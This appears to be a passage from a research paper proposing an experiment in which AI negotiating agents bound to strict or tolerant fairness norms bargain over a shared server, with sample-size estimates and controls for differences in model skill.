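A direct test would need a bargaining problem in which reasonable norms lead to different deals, such as the server shared by A and B. All the agents would run on the same model with the same negotiating instructions, so that they are equally skilled. A separate program would enforce each agent's acceptance rule by blocking any deal outside its acceptance set. One group of agents could accept only the Nash solution, another only the egalitarian solution, and a third either one. A fourth could use graded acceptance.

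Researchers could randomly assign agents tolerant or strict fairness rules and vary how common each rule is, whether partners can see an agent's rule, and whether partners can learn from earlier deals. The main outcome should be the average payoff over all negotiations, including failed ones, so that agents that rescue difficult deals don't appear to do worse.

Such an experiment could test the break-even formula's predictions. Suppose 10% of B's agents insist on the egalitarian split, 60% are flexible and the rest accept only the Nash split. If flexible partners give way to a strict agent, A should average 45 by being strict and 43.3 by being tolerant. Individual results vary much more than that, so the researchers would need about 820 negotiations under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Zhou and colleagues ran 135 per condition,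 but the MIT competition was easily large enough.

Strictness should be more advantageous when agents can choose their partners. If A can leave a partner that refuses and meet another a round later, with a discount factor of 0.9, a strict A should average 49.5. Its advantage over a tolerant A that takes the first acceptable offer grows from 1.7 to 6.1. The researchers should therefore run the experiment both with assigned partners and with freely chosen ones. Anthropic's many reruns of the Project Swap market suggest that this is practical.

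Keeping skill constant would be the hardest part. An agent whose rule allows only one split has a simpler job than one that must judge when to fall back on a second norm, so a weak model might apply the strict rule well but the tolerant one badly. The experiment would then make strictness look better than it is. The researchers could first test the models on sample offers and keep only those that apply all the rules without mistakes. They could then repeat the experiment with a stronger model. If tolerance did relatively better, the first model's lack of skill would be a likely reason.
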